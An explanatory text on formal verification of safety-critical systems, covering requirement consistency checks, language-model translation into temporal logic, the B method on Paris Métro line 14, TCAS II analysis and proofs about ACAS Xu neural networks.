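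### The fuel gauge in Scania's trucks

The manufacturer Scania installs a fuel level display in all its heavy vehicles. One safety requirement is that, while the parking brake is off, the display must not show more fuel than the tank contains. In *Model-Checking-based vs. SMT-based Consistency Analysis of Industrial Embedded Systems Requirements*, Filipovikj, Rodriguez-Navas and Seceleanu (2018) checked the display's 23 requirements with a solver and with a model checker to see which approach suits industry better.

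Filipovikj and colleagues translated the requirements into 36 logical assertions for the solver. It could not handle all of them at first, but after some simplification it usually finished in under 10 seconds. The model checker took less than 60 seconds, a difference they do not consider large. They found the model checker's model much harder to build. It consisted of 32 small state machines, one for each requirement and nine for outside events such as a change in the parking brake. The documentation did not record how often or in what order these events could occur, so the researchers let them happen at any time.

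Both methods found the requirements consistent. The model checker also found a run that actively fulfilled 20 of them at the same time, which rules out vacuous satisfaction for those 20. The other three described behaviour that could not occur together with the rest. But both methods checked only whether some combination of values satisfies the requirements, the same check that misled the students. The times are therefore a poor guide to how long a realizability check of the display would take.

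### Translation by language models

All these checks require formulas, but most engineers write requirements in prose. Ma, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Natural Language and Formal Specification*, tested how well language models translate 112 requirements from two aerospace systems into linear temporal logic, which adds operators such as "always", "eventually" and "until" to ordinary logic. With a plain instruction and no examples, GPT-4o translated 49 correctly, or 43.8%. Ma and colleagues' own system, Req2LTL, uses a language model to break each sentence into a tree of simple statements and relations, then applies fixed rules to assemble the formula. It translated 88.4% correctly and got 13 requirements wrong.

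GPT-4o identified 98.5% of the elementary statements, such as "the mode is valid", but often combined them wrongly. In one requirement, a navigation system in a certain mode "will be set" to one of four computations. GPT-4o's formula required this immediately, whereas the reference translation required it eventually. Both formulas are well-formed, so a syntax check cannot show which one the engineer meant.

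The reference translations are also open to dispute. Another requirement is that the aircraft average the angles from two inertial navigation modules unless it switches to a single module or regains its GPS signal. Ma and colleagues translate "unless" with the operator "until", which in its standard form requires that one of the two exceptions eventually happen. A flight that uses both modules to the end without regaining GPS would violate this formula, although the English sentence seems to allow it. GPT-4o's version, which Ma and colleagues count as wrong, does not have this problem.

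A realizability check will catch some bad translations. The pump's formula caused a conflict because it required an exact flow where the prose set only an upper limit. A translation that requires too little makes a contract easier to realize, so the check is likely to pass without revealing that part of the requirement is missing.

Newer models appear to do better. Newcomb and Ochoa (2026), in *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic*, tested six of them, including GPT 5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, on 15 requirements of varying difficulty. They judged all 450 resulting formulas by hand, using their own translations only as a guide because a prose requirement often has more than one correct formalization. They concluded that general-purpose models without special training are becoming viable assistants for this work. They also point out that people without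 training in formal methods cannot easily tell whether a formula matches the intended meaning. To help such readers, Newcomb and Ochoa had each model explain which phrase corresponds to which part of its formula, and they suggest drawing the formula as a timeline. But the explanation comes from the same model as the formula, so it may contain the same misreading.

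## Paris Métro line 14: proving that code follows from its model

A proof that a contract is realizable shows that some program could meet it. Programmers still have to write that program, and they can make mistakes that checking the requirements won't catch. For line 14 of the Paris Métro, which has run without drivers since October 1998, engineers proved that the code follows from its model.

*Météor* (Behm, Benoit and colleagues, 1999) is the developers' own account of the project. Matra Transport International built the train control system for RATP, the operator of the Métro, and used the B method for the safety-critical software in the control units on the trains, beside the track and for the whole line. In B, engineers write a model in logic and set theory, then add detail in steps and prove at each step that the new version conforms to the previous one. Abrial writes in *Formal Methods*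 that the safety-critical part controls the running and stopping of the trains and the opening of the doors, and makes up a third of the software.

RATP had learned from an earlier system, SACEM, which it introduced on the regional line RER A in 1988. *B* (Pelhate, 2001), a presentation by the head of RATP's safety software workshop, reports that SACEM's specification was ambiguous, that its consistency and completeness were hard to measure, and that nobody could be sure the tests were sufficient. Engineers then rewrote the specification formally and tried to prove the software against it. They found about 20 errors in design or coding, and the system entered service a year late.

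### One train in a block

Railways divide track into blocks, and a train may normally enter a block only if it is empty. A model of one block needs a single variable, the number *n* of trains in it. The safety requirement becomes an *invariant*, a statement that must always hold:

0 ≤ n ≤ 1

Let *n* start at 0, and define two operations, where := means "becomes":

admit: n := n + 1

release: n := n − 1

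Each operation creates a *proof obligation*, a formula that someone has to prove before the model counts as correct. One assumes that the invariant holds before the operation and has to show that it holds afterwards. For "admit" this gives

0 ≤ n ≤ 1 ⇒ 0 ≤ n + 1 ≤ 1

The proof fails, because if *n* is 1, the right side requires 2 ≤ 1. The model lets a second train into an occupied block. The failed proof also points to the repair, since n + 1 ≤ 1 is true only if n ≤ 0. The engineer therefore gives "admit" the precondition n = 0, and the obligation becomes

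(0 ≤ n ≤ 1 and n = 0) ⇒ 0 ≤ n + 1 ≤ 1

This is true. "Release" needs the precondition n = 1 for a similar reason.

The proofs form an induction. The invariant holds at the start and neither operation can break it, so it holds after any sequence of arrivals and departures. Unlike a model checker's search, the proof also works when there are infinitely many states. The textbook chapter *Controlling Cars on a Bridge* uses the same pattern for an island and its bridge, which together may hold at most *d* cars. The obligation n + 1 ≤ d fails there too, until the model admits cars only while n < d. A single proof then covers every value of *d*.

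Lecture slides from the University of Freiburg's *Software Engineering Lecture 04* give the general check for an operation with precondition *P*, action *S* and invariant *I*. In symbols, it is

(I and P) ⇒ [S] I

Here [*S*] *I* is the condition that must hold before the action for *I* to hold after it. For a simple assignment, a program can calculate this condition by substitution, as in the example, where it replaces *n* with *n* + 1 in the invariant.

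*Foundations of the B Method* describes an operation as performing to its specification if called within its precondition. The caller is responsible for meeting that precondition, so the developers also have to prove that every part of the program calls "admit" only when the block is empty. Event-B, a later form of the method for whole systems, including equipment and procedures, uses *guards* instead, and an event cannot occur unless its guard is true.

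The invariant doesn't require any train to move, so a model that never admitted a train would satisfy it. Abrial therefore describes a second kind of property, that a given event will certainly occur within a finite time, which needs its own proof.

### From the model to Ada

The program might store a yes-or-no value, *occupied*, instead of a number. In a *refinement*, the engineer writes a more detailed model with the new variable and states how it corresponds to the old one:

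occupied = true ⇔ n = 1

In the new model, "admit" sets *occupied* to true. The obligation is to show that if the two models correspond before the operation, they still correspond after each performs its own version. The old model goes from 0 to 1 and the new one from false to true, so they still correspond. If a programmer had written "occupied := false" by mistake, the new model would be at false while the old one was at 1, and the proof would fail. Because the models still correspond, the engineer doesn't have to prove again that the block never holds two trains.

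A refinement can also settle a choice that the model above it left open. *Applying a Formal Method in Industry* (Lecomte, Deharbe and colleagues, 2020) describes a typical automatic pilot whose main function runs once per cycle. Its specification states what must be true of the results but not how to calculate them. If the specification contained the algorithm, the proof would compare the program with a copy of itself. The SCR tables for the A-7 could not leave such choices open, because their checker treated every free choice as an error.

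The last refinement is written in B0, a restricted part of the language. B0 has no sets or quantifiers ("for every", "there is"), which makes it close to an ordinary program (Leuschel, 2024, *Programming in B*). For line 14, a translator turned this refinement into Ada, a programming language common in safety-critical work, and the engineers did not modify the Ada code.

### 27,800 proof obligations

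Pelhate counts 1,150 components in the line 14 model. Abrial compares the project with a later one, the driverless shuttle at Roissy airport:

| | Line 14 | Roissy shuttle |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of B | 115,000 | 183,000 |
| Lines of Ada | 86,000 | 158,000 |
| Proof obligations | 27,800 | 43,610 |
| Proved with human help | 8.1% | 3.3% |
| Effort for those proofs | 7.1 person-months | 4.6 person-months |

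Atelier B, the tool that implements the method, proved 91.9% of the line 14 obligations automatically and left about 2,250 for people to prove. Abrial calculated the effort from an average of 15 manual proofs per working day, so the figure doesn't include time spent writing the models. The shuttle project produced almost twice as much code with less proof work, which Abrial attributes to a tool that partly automated refinement. But the shuttle's requirements were adapted from an older system in Chicago, and this caused problems that the team discovered only while developing the model.

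Neither project tested its program units separately. The engineers relied on the proofs and on tests of the software as a whole, all of which succeeded. Lecomte and colleagues report that nobody detected a bug in the line 14 software after the proof was complete, during functional validation, integration, on-site testing or more than 20 years of operation.

This is a remarkable record, but the people reporting it have an interest in the method. Abrial created B, and Lecomte and colleagues work for ClearSy, the company behind Atelier B. Their claim covers only the third of the software that was developed in B. Without a conventionally developed version of the same software, one can't tell how many bugs the proofs prevented. Pelhate puts the cost at about the same as conventional development and validation, with higher quality and safety.

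The method has since spread to many other metros. Siemens adapted the line 14 product for several other lines, including line 4 in Paris, and Lecomte and colleagues count more than 100 lines that use a similar product from Alstom. *Interfacing Automatic Proof Agents in Atelier B* (2017) mentions a controller with 160,000 proof obligations and notes that the proofs, although mostly automatic, are still a substantial part of the cost of such projects.

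### What the proof takes for granted

If the detector in the block misses a train, *n* is 0 and the software admits a second train, even though every proof is valid. The variable describes the track only while the sensors work. *Controlling Cars on a Bridge* makes the same point about its controller, which is correct only while its assumptions about the surroundings hold, including that drivers stop at a red light.

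The proof also assumes that the computer executes the program correctly. Behm and colleagues report that Matra combined B with a "Vital Coded Processor", a technique that stores check data with each value so that a hardware fault shows up as a mismatch. The software on line 14 runs in cycles of 350 milliseconds, but Pelhate says that B did not cover real-time behaviour or the basic software that the program runs on.

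*Refining interfaces* (2009) points out that the generated code has the model's properties only if the code generator is correct, and the same goes for the compiler that turns the Ada into machine code. Atelier B was not formally developed. Its users can also add mathematical rules to help it find proofs, and a false rule could let it prove something false. In another project, which Lecomte and colleagues present as typical, engineers added 3,000 rules. The tool proved 85% of these automatically, and people had to prove the rest by hand.

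A contradiction among the assumptions is more dangerous because it makes the proofs easier, as it did for the students' microwave oven. If one assumption in a model is that every block is at least 200 metres long, and another is that none is longer than 150, any obligation that assumes both is trivially true. Ruíz Barradas, Burdy and Déharbe warn in *Existence Proof Obligations for Constraints, Properties and Invariants in Atelier B* (2020) that this essentially voids the whole development. An existence proof removes the danger because it is in effect a consistency check on the assumptions.

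Even consistent assumptions about the track may not fit the actual line. In the early 2000s, according to Lecomte and colleagues, people checked track data by hand, typically 100,000 items against 1,000 rules, which took more than six months. Since 2003, engineers have written the rules in B's mathematical language and used a program to check the data, which takes minutes once the rules are written.

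### An "or" that should be an "and"

There is no higher-level model to prove the top-level model against, so the modellers have to notice if its source document is wrong or unclear. This happened with Hybrid Level 3, a concept within the European Train Control System that lets trains follow each other more closely. It divides each stretch of track that has a train detector into smaller virtual sections, and a computer uses the trains' position reports to work out which sections are free.

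In 2017, Hansen, Leuschel and colleagues translated the published specification into B (*Using a Formal B Model at Runtime in a Demonstration*). They had no time to refine the model into code, so they ran it directly in a program called ProB and used it to control real trains on a test track. They reported more than 30 issues to the people who wrote the specification.

One of these was found in much the same way as the missing precondition in the block example. An invariant in the model required every registered train to have a reported integrity status, meaning whether it still has all its wagons. ProB immediately found a violation, because a train registers before it sends its first report. The specification did not clearly determine what to assume in the meantime, so Hansen and colleagues chose the cautious option and treated the train's integrity as unconfirmed.

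Another rule concerns "ghost trains", unidentified objects that occupy the track. Under this rule, when a detector reports that a stretch is occupied, the system should suspect a ghost if no train has permission to be there *or* it has not located any train there. But the detector usually reports a train before the train reports its own position, so the system would briefly treat a train with permission to enter as a ghost. Hansen and colleagues concluded that the "or" should be an "and".

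That mistake would mainly disrupt traffic. They also found a sequence of events after which a train with no radio connection stood on a section marked as free, so the system could have let another train enter that section.

In *An Event-B model of the hybrid ERTMS/ETCS level 3 standard* (2018), Mammar, Frappier and colleagues independently modelled the same document in four refinements. They proved that trains equipped with the system do not collide, but could not complete the proof obligations for the rules that update the virtual sections, because those rules were ambiguous. The two teams used different models, so this safety proof doesn't rule out the danger that Hansen and colleagues found.

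### Following the code back to the requirement

Errors like these enter when people write the first model, which they have to check against a prose document. After that step, the B method leaves much less to human judgement. In the block example, the requirement that two trains never share a block becomes 0 ≤ n ≤ 1, the number n becomes the variable *occupied*, and a translator turns the operations on that variable into Ada. People check the first step by reading, proofs check the refinement, and engineers can examine the translator separately. If someone changes a model, the tool generates the proof obligations again, and at least one will be unprovable if the models no longer agree. An engineer can trace why the program keeps out a second train back to the requirement. This is not possible with a trained network, because training produces no models between the requirement and the network.

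## From TCAS II to ACAS Xu: why the checks do not carry over to learned weights

Engineers have specified aircraft collision avoidance both as written rules and as trained networks, so we can compare the two to see what is lost in moving from rules to networks. The written version is the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System II (TCAS II), which US regulations require on commercial aircraft that carry 30 or more passengers. It tracks up to 30 other aircraft. If one comes too close, TCAS II first warns the pilot and then suggests a vertical manoeuvre, such as "climb", "increase descent" or "do not descend".

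The TCAS II requirements take up about 400 pages. A group led by Nancy Leveson at Irvine, California, wrote them in the Requirements State Machine Language (RSML), which it developed with TCAS II as the test case. The formal text became the official requirements. An RSML model consists of states, which may contain other states, and transitions between them. For example, an intruding aircraft can have the status Other-Traffic, Proximate-Traffic, Potential-Threat or Threat. Each transition has an event that triggers it and usually a condition that must be true at that moment.

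Avionics engineers did not find logical formulas natural, so RSML puts the conditions in tables. Chan, Anderson and colleagues (1998), in *Model Checking Large Software Specifications*, illustrate this with an invented low-altitude alarm, which goes from off to on under this condition:

| | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| aircraft is in the Low layer | T | T | T |
| altitude is below 1,000 | T | · | · |
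| altitude is below 1,500 | · | T | · |
| previous altitude was below 1,500 | · | T | · |
| aircraft left the Mid layer at least 5 time units ago | · | · | T |

A dot means the row doesn't matter. A column is true if all its rows marked T are true, and the whole condition is true if at least one column is true.

### Comparing transitions in pairs

Mats Heimdahl and Leveson built a tool to check such models. It applies the A-7's coverage and disjointness checks, which they called completeness and consistency, to the conditions on the transitions out of a state. The completeness check is stricter than the rule for the A-7's mode tables, where a missing entry meant "no change". With this tool, the engineer also has to write down the cases in which nothing happens, so the tool can report a forgotten case.

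Heimdahl and Leveson found conflicting transitions in early versions of the specification for the sensitivity level, which determines the size of the protected airspace around the aircraft. The level could go either up or down under the same conditions.

The tool compared conditions without working out which states the system can reach. This made the analysis simple, but the user had to decide whether a reported conflict could ever occur. The tool also compared only transitions with the same trigger, so it could miss a conflict between transitions with different triggers if both triggers happened at the same time.

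### Four million false alarms

The first version of the tool treated every elementary statement as a separate true-or-false variable. It therefore treated "altitude above 10,050" and "altitude below 1,950" as unrelated, and could report a conflict that arises only when both are true, which is impossible. *On the analysis needs when verifying state-based software requirements*, a later experience report on the same work, concludes that avoiding large numbers of false reports often requires a theorem prover.

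Arithmetic was only part of the problem. In *Automated Integrative Analysis of State-Based Requirements*, Czerny and Heimdahl compared two transitions out of the Proximate-Traffic state, one that downgrades the intruder because it is no longer close and one that upgrades it to a threat. The tool reported more than four million potential conflicts between them.

Czerny and Heimdahl suspected that the model lacked some fact, and they found a missing one about altitude reporting. One input records whether the other aircraft is reporting its altitude, and a separate part of the model tracks the same thing with the states Yes, Lost and No. Whenever the input is true, that part must be in the state Yes, but the model didn't include this fact. After they added it and switched on some simple reasoning about related statements, the tool found no conflicts. They also gave the original conditions to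 a theorem prover, which ran for over a day before they stopped it. With the added fact, it finished in 45 seconds.

Czerny and Heimdahl examined another 14 pairs of transitions. Five were immediately found to be consistent. For the other nine, the theorem prover left between one and 46 reported conflicts per pair, and these looked real when they inspected them by hand. But the people who maintained the specification replied that, in their version of RSML, a transition out of an outer state takes precedence over one out of a state inside it, so there was no conflict. As with Becker's overtaking rule, the reports came from how the analysts had interpreted the document.

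### "Climb", with a target rate of descent

Chan and colleagues, at the University of Washington, used a model checker, which explores the reachable states. They checked the part that combines the advisories for individual intruders into a single one for the pilot, about 30% of a preliminary version of the TCAS II specification from March 1993. They left the part that tracks the intruder almost unconstrained. The resulting model had about 10⁶⁵ states. The model checker represented sets of states as logical formulas and processed each set as a whole, and none of the checks the team lists took more than seven minutes.

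The model checker found the known conflicts over the sensitivity level and confirmed that a later draft did not contain them. Chan and colleagues then checked properties specific to collision avoidance. According to a document on TCAS II, the system never tells a pilot to descend faster when the aircraft is below 1,450 feet above the ground. The draft allowed this because one condition contained ">" where it needed "≤". They had already noticed this typing error while translating the specification, and the model checker showed that it made the ban last for only one step.

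Another fault was new to them. Besides the advisory, the pilot sees a target for the vertical speed, which a separate function with eight cases determines. The model checker found this sequence:

| Moment | Advisory | Target vertical speed |
|---|---|---|
| an intruder appears | Descend | −1,500 ft/min or lower |
| later | Increase descent | −2,500 ft/min |
| one time unit after that | Climb | −1,500 ft/min or lower |

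In the last row, the pilot would read "climb" next to a target for descending. The disjointness check does not catch this contradiction between the two outputs, because each output has exactly one value at every moment. Chan and colleagues had no access to later versions, so they could not say whether the fault remained.

Some of the counterexamples the researchers found were false. In one, the intruder's part of the model switched from "increase climb" to "increase descent" in a single step, which the full specification forbids. They ruled out such jumps and ran the check again. They also had to substitute arbitrary values for two calculations that multiply or divide variables, because their method can't represent those operations efficiently. They could not check whether two aircraft that follow their advisories will avoid a collision, because the specification doesn't describe how pilots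 and aircraft respond.

### Scores instead of rules

ACAS X is a family of systems planned to replace TCAS II, partly because TCAS II often raises unnecessary alarms. Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026) describe two members of the family in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*. ACAS Xa gives vertical advisories and is meant to replace TCAS II directly, while ACAS Xu, for uncrewed aircraft, adds horizontal advisories.

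Nobody writes the conditions for these advisories by hand. Engineers describe the encounter as a *Markov decision process*, a model that gives the probability of each next situation for every possible action. An optimisation program then calculates a score for each advisory *a* in each situation *s*. In its basic form, the calculation is

Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) · max Q(s′, a′)

*R* is the immediate reward, which is strongly negative for a near-collision and slightly negative for disturbing the pilot. *P* is the probability that *s′* comes next. The sum is over all possible next situations, and the maximum is over the next advisory *a′*. The system issues the advisory with the best score.

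"Avoid collisions" and "avoid needless alarms" conflict in many encounters. In a set of rules, this would be an error for someone to resolve, but the optimisation trades one aim against the other using rewards the engineers chose. The resulting table is equally free of contradictions whether those rewards were chosen well or badly.

The scores form a table whose raw size Christensen and colleagues put at hundreds of gigabytes. A version of the horizontal table for ACAS Xu, reduced by a factor of about 180, still exceeds 2 gigabytes, while a current flight management computer has 512 megabytes of memory. Researchers therefore trained small networks to approximate the table. The best-known prototype for ACAS Xu has 45 of them, one for each combination of five previous advisories and nine values for the time remaining. Each network takes the distance to the intruder, two angles and the two speeds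 as inputs, and returns five scores, for "clear of conflict", "weak left", "weak right", "strong left" and "strong right".

### Exactly one answer for any weights

Running the two RSML checks on one of these networks would mean checking five conditions, one for each advisory, of the form "this advisory has the best score". Completeness requires that at least one condition be true for every input, and consistency requires that no two be true for the same input.

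Both hold automatically. A list of five numbers always has a best one, and if two are equal, a fixed rule such as "take the first" picks between them. This argument does not mention the weights, so it applies equally to a well-trained network, a badly trained one and one with random weights. A check that no network can fail gives no information about any of them. (The same is true of the table of scores, so the checks had already lost their point before anyone trained a network.)

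The checks were informative for the A-7 and TCAS II because people had written the conditions separately, so the conditions could conflict or leave cases uncovered. A network returns exactly one answer for every input, so it has no such gaps or conflicts, but the mistakes that cause them can still be present. Nine of the gaps in the A-7 tables arose because the people who wrote them had overlooked one value of a variable. If a team made the same mistake in its training data, the network would still return an answer for the overlooked value, even though it had not been trained on any example with that value.

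Conflicts can disappear in the same way. On a cold day with the pressurised tank at 9 bar, one rule requires the valve to be open and the other requires it to be shut. A solver given both rules would report a contradiction. If a team instead trained a network on the decisions of operators, about half of whom followed each rule, the network might score "open" at 0.51 and "shut" at 0.49, and the valve would open. The only trace of the contradiction would be the small difference between the two scores, which can have many other causes.

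### Where contradictions can still arise

The requirements for a network can still conflict with each other. Suppose one requirement forbids the advisory "clear of conflict" when the intruder is within 2,000 feet, and another requires it when the intruder is flying away. Both apply to an intruder that is 1,500 feet away and departing. A solver can find this conflict without the network, just as it did for the valve. It makes sense to check the requirements first, because no network can meet both, and the team might otherwise spend a long time retraining a network when the fault is in the requirements.

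A network can also conflict with a requirement. Verifying a network usually means checking for this kind of conflict, and a solver can search for an input at which the requirement fails.

Finally, the 45 networks can conflict with each other. The system switches between them as the encounter develops, so one might output "strong left" and the next, a moment later, "strong right". Each output is a single advisory, but a pilot or autopilot that follows them in turn could fly more or less straight ahead. The contradictory display in TCAS II was also a conflict between two well-defined parts. Finding such conflicts requires specifying how the outputs should fit together and checking the networks jointly, including how the aircraft moves between outputs.

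### What the older checks relied on

The fact that removed four million false alarms stated a known relation between two named quantities. The inputs and outputs of an ACAS Xu network also have names, so an analyst can add facts about them, for example by excluding speeds that no aircraft can reach. Without such facts, a verifier may report a counterexample that could never occur in flight, so this source of false alarms does carry over to networks. But the units between input and output have no declared meaning. Someone may notice that a unit is active mostly when the intruder is on the left, but nobody specified this, and further training may change it.

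Names also let analysts divide the work. The A-7 checker could skip most pairs of rows because they started from different modes. Chan and colleagues could analyse 30% of TCAS II because that part depended on the rest through a limited number of states and events. Splitting ACAS Xu into 45 networks divides the work in a similar way, but within each network, a unit usually receives output from every unit in the previous layer.

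One can still divide a network into cases by which of its ReLUs are active, since the network is a linear formula within each case. With 300 units there are up to 2³⁰⁰ (about 10⁹⁰) combinations, although many of them cannot occur. The TCAS II model had 10⁶⁵ states, so the number alone is not the obstacle. The more serious difference is that an engineer recognises the situation described by a mode such as "the pressure is too low", while a combination of active units need not correspond to any recognisable situation.

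When a check on TCAS II failed, the analysts could locate the error. One error was a single ">", and another was in the seventh of eight cases in the function for the target speed. When a network gives a wrong advisory, analysts can calculate how much each weight contributed to the score. But no document states what any weight should have been, so they cannot identify a particular weight as the mistake.

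Repairs are harder for a related reason. Changing ">" to "≤" affects the transitions that use that condition. To see what happens in a network, take Bollig's readable example, which returns the larger of its two inputs:

output = ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + ReLU(x₂) − ReLU(−x₂)

Suppose the answer for inputs 3 and 2 should be 3.5 instead of 3, and everything else should stay the same. Raising the weight of x₁ from 1 to 7/6 corrects that answer, because the first unit then gives 3.5 − 2 = 1.5, and the total is 3.5. But it also raises the answer for 30 and 20 from 30 to 35, and the answer for 4 and 1 from 4 to about 4.67. The weight affects the output for every pair of positive inputs where x₁ is larger. In a trained network with thousands of weights, the side effects are much harder to predict, so any earlier test or proof has to be repeated.

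This contrast has limits. Czerny and Heimdahl call correcting a reported inconsistency in written requirements a difficult problem, and they leave it to the analyst. Engineers can also handle a network's known errors by storing the correct advisories in a separate lookup table, but they are then repairing the table and leaving the network unchanged.

Finally, neural networks lack the chain of proofs from requirement to code that the developers of line 14 had. LogicalHacking, a website on formal verification research, points out that certification standards, such as EN 50128 for railway software, usually rely on an implementation that people can verify against a specification. It argues that a neural network has no implementation that describes its behaviour precisely in human-readable form.

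ACAS Xu is a partial exception. Christensen and colleagues describe a certification argument that treats the original table as the specification, so a system that agrees with the table everywhere meets its requirements. This is a legitimate proof obligation, and a much clearer one than most networks can have, but it connects the network only to the table. An engineer who asks why the system advised a left turn can trace the advice to a set of scores, and from there to the rewards and probabilities used in the optimisation, but will not find a rule about left turns.

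### If every weight is known

One could object that a network is about as open to mathematical analysis as a program can be. Anyone who has the file can read every weight and reproduce every step of the calculation, and an ordinary feed-forward network has no loops that might run forever. On this view, LogicalHacking's complaint is only about readability, which a solver doesn't need.

This objection is right about whether proof is possible. In one respect, ReLU networks are even easier to check than TCAS II. Chan and colleagues could not handle conditions that multiply one variable by another, such as a speed by a time, and they show that model checking with such conditions is at least as hard as factoring whole numbers. A ReLU network with fixed weights multiplies variables only by constants. If the requirement is also linear, an exact verifier can in principle determine whether the network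 meets it by checking each combination of active units, though this may take a long time.

Engineers can prove things about a network even if it is called a "black box", but this doesn't show that the network has parts they can reason about separately. Like a network's weights, a program's machine code is fully known. If the source code were lost, engineers could still prove things about the program, and they might reconstruct some of its original structure, because a programmer put it there. With a trained network, nobody can be sure in advance that there is such a structure to find.

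Training may produce a network with meaningful parts, like the first unit in Bollig's readable network, which calculates by how much x₁ exceeds x₂. Researchers have tried to base proofs on parts they identified in a small transformer, the type of network used in language models. Whether this works has to be tested for each network. The question does not arise for an RSML specification, because engineers wrote its parts themselves.

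Knowing a network's arithmetic also doesn't tell us what to prove about it. Heimdahl and Leveson's tool could check every pair of conditions in the TCAS II requirements document, so it could find the problem with the sensitivity level without anyone suspecting it first. A network's weights don't provide a similar list of things to check. Somebody had to write down what the ACAS Xu prototypes were supposed to do before Reluplex, an early solver for neural networks, could prove anything about them.

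## ACAS Xu: proving properties of a trained network

In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) wrote down ten properties that the ACAS Xu prototypes ought to have and tried to prove them with a solver they had built for the purpose. Earlier certification work on ACAS Xu included tests in 1.5 million simulated encounters. But a network accepts any combination of distances, angles and speeds, so testing always leaves infinitely many inputs untried. The annual competition for network verifiers still uses these properties, so we can compare the solver's 2017 results with those of the best current tools.

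### Two of the ten properties

Each of the 45 networks maps five inputs to five scores through six hidden layers with a total of 300 ReLU units. The system issues the advisory with the lowest score. In the constraints below, ρ is the distance to the intruder in feet, θ is the direction to the intruder, and ψ is the intruder's heading relative to one's own. Both angles are in radians and run from −π to π. The speeds of one's own aircraft and the intruder, v_own and v_int, are in feet per second.

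| | Property 1 | Property 3 |
|---|---|---|
| **In words** | If the intruder is distant and much slower than one's own aircraft, the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a fixed threshold. | If the intruder is directly ahead and approaching, the network does not advise "clear of conflict". |
| **Inputs** | ρ ≥ 55,947.691, v_own ≥ 1,145, v_int ≤ 60 | 1,500 ≤ ρ ≤ 1,800, −0.06 ≤ θ ≤ 0.06, ψ ≥ 3.10, v_own ≥ 980, v_int ≥ 960 |
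| **Output** | "clear of conflict" scores at most 1,500 | "clear of conflict" does not have the lowest score |

To prove property 3, the solver searches for an input within these limits at which "clear of conflict" scores no higher than any of the other four advisories. If there is none, the property holds.

Property 1 requires the score for "clear of conflict" to be below 1,500, but the system would still advise a turn if the score for "weak left" were lower. Property 2 covers the same inputs and requires only that "clear of conflict" not have the highest score. A network could therefore satisfy both properties and still tell the pilot to turn because of a slow aircraft more than nine nautical miles away. Properties 6 and 10 do require "clear of conflict" for distant intruders, but each applies to only one of the 45 networks.

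### Bounds for a network with two units

A network with one input and two ReLU units is enough to show how such a proof works:

f(x) = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1), with x from −1 to 2

Suppose we want to prove that the output never exceeds 1.2. From the formula, f is 0 up to x = 0, then rises with x, and stays at 1 from x = 1 onwards. Nobody can draw a graph for 300 units and five inputs, so a verifier has to work without one.

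*Bound propagation* computes, layer by layer, limits within which a network's values must lie for a whole set of inputs. The simplest version uses intervals:

ReLU(x) lies between 0 and 2

ReLU(x − 1) lies between 0 and 1

f(x) lies between 0 − 1 = −1 and 2 − 0 = 2

These limits are correct but too wide to prove the property. For f to reach 2, the first unit must be 2 and the second 0. But the first unit is 2 only when x is 2, and the second is then 1. The calculation treats the two units as if they varied independently, although both depend on the same x.

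A better method keeps track of x. If the input *z* of a ReLU can lie anywhere between a negative number *l* and a positive number *u*, the graph of the ReLU lies between two straight lines:

λz ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l)

The slope λ of the lower line can be any number from 0 to 1. For an upper bound on f, we need the upper line for the first unit and the lower line for the second. With λ = 2/3, this gives

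f(x) ≤ 2(x + 1)/3 − 2(x − 1)/3 = 4/3

The two x terms cancel. A similar calculation with a slope of 1/3 gives a lower bound of −1/3. The range has shrunk, but the upper bound of 4/3 is still slightly too high to prove that f stays below 1.2.

*Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (Vorobyov and Ilyushin, 2026) describes the algorithms that verifiers use for this. CROWN is the linear method, and its refinement, α-CROWN, searches for the best slope for each unit. Both are sound but not exact, so the verifier returns "unknown" when the bounds are too wide.

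### Splitting the problem

We can now split the inputs at x = 1. From −1 to 1, the second unit is always 0, so f is ReLU(x), which lies between 0 and 1. From 1 to 2, both units pass their input through, so f = x − (x − 1) = 1. Intervals alone would still give 0 to 2 for this part, so the proof needs the linear method as well. The two parts cover every input, so f always lies between 0 and 1, which proves the property.

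This is *branch and bound*, the method behind the best current verifiers. Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Mining Verdict Boundaries for Neural Network Verification*, set out the steps:

1. Compute bounds for the whole problem, and from them the margin by which the property is sure to hold.
2. If the margin is positive, the problem is solved.
3. Otherwise, choose a ReLU whose state is still open and create two subproblems. In one its input is at least zero, and in the other it is negative.
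4. Treat each subproblem in the same way. Once every subproblem has a positive margin, the property is proved.

If the property is false, some subproblem will never reach a positive margin. If we had tried to prove that f stays below 0.9, the half from 1 to 2 would have remained unproved, and any point in it, such as x = 1.5, would have been a counterexample.

Each undecided ReLU can double the number of cases, so an ACAS Xu network can have up to 2³⁰⁰. In practice, the solver has far fewer to check, because fixing one unit narrows the bounds on the units after it, and many of those then have only one possible state. Katz and colleagues often found that splitting about 10% of the units settled the rest. For property 8, their search went 69 splits deep. A full tree of that depth would have about 6 × 10²⁰ branches, but the solver made only 116,697 splits.

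Ren and colleagues ran a leading verifier on five image networks and reported tree sizes from 163 to 2,535. They found that the margin nearly always grows from one split to the next, so their own tool skips several levels at a time. This cut average running time by 17% to 30%.

The difficulty of a proof depends on the network's weights as well as on the function it computes. One of the competition's benchmarks uses a program that rewrites a network to compute exactly the same function with more of its units left undecided. The new network satisfies the same properties, but proving this takes longer.

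### Contradictory rules as a network

Better bounds help with many networks, but probably no method is fast for all of them. Katz and colleagues proved that verifying a ReLU network is *NP-complete*. Nobody knows an algorithm that is always fast for any NP-complete problem, and a fast algorithm for one would give a fast algorithm for all of them. The proof turns logical formulas into networks, and the valve rules from the beginning can illustrate it.

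Let P be 1 if the pressure is above 8 bar and 0 if it is not. Let T be 1 if it is colder than 5 °C, and V be 1 if the valve is open. The first rule, "P implies V", means the same as "not P, or V". In the network, "not P" becomes 1 − P, and "a or b" becomes

1 − ReLU(1 − a − b)

This is 1 if at least one of the two inputs is 1, and 0 if both are 0. The two rules then become

rule 1: 1 − ReLU(P − V)

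rule 2: 1 − ReLU(T + V − 1)

The network adds these two values, so its output is 2 exactly when the valve obeys both rules. On a cold day with high pressure, P and T are both 1, and the output is 1 whether the valve is open or shut. A verifier that proves the output is never 2 for these inputs has proved that the rules conflict.

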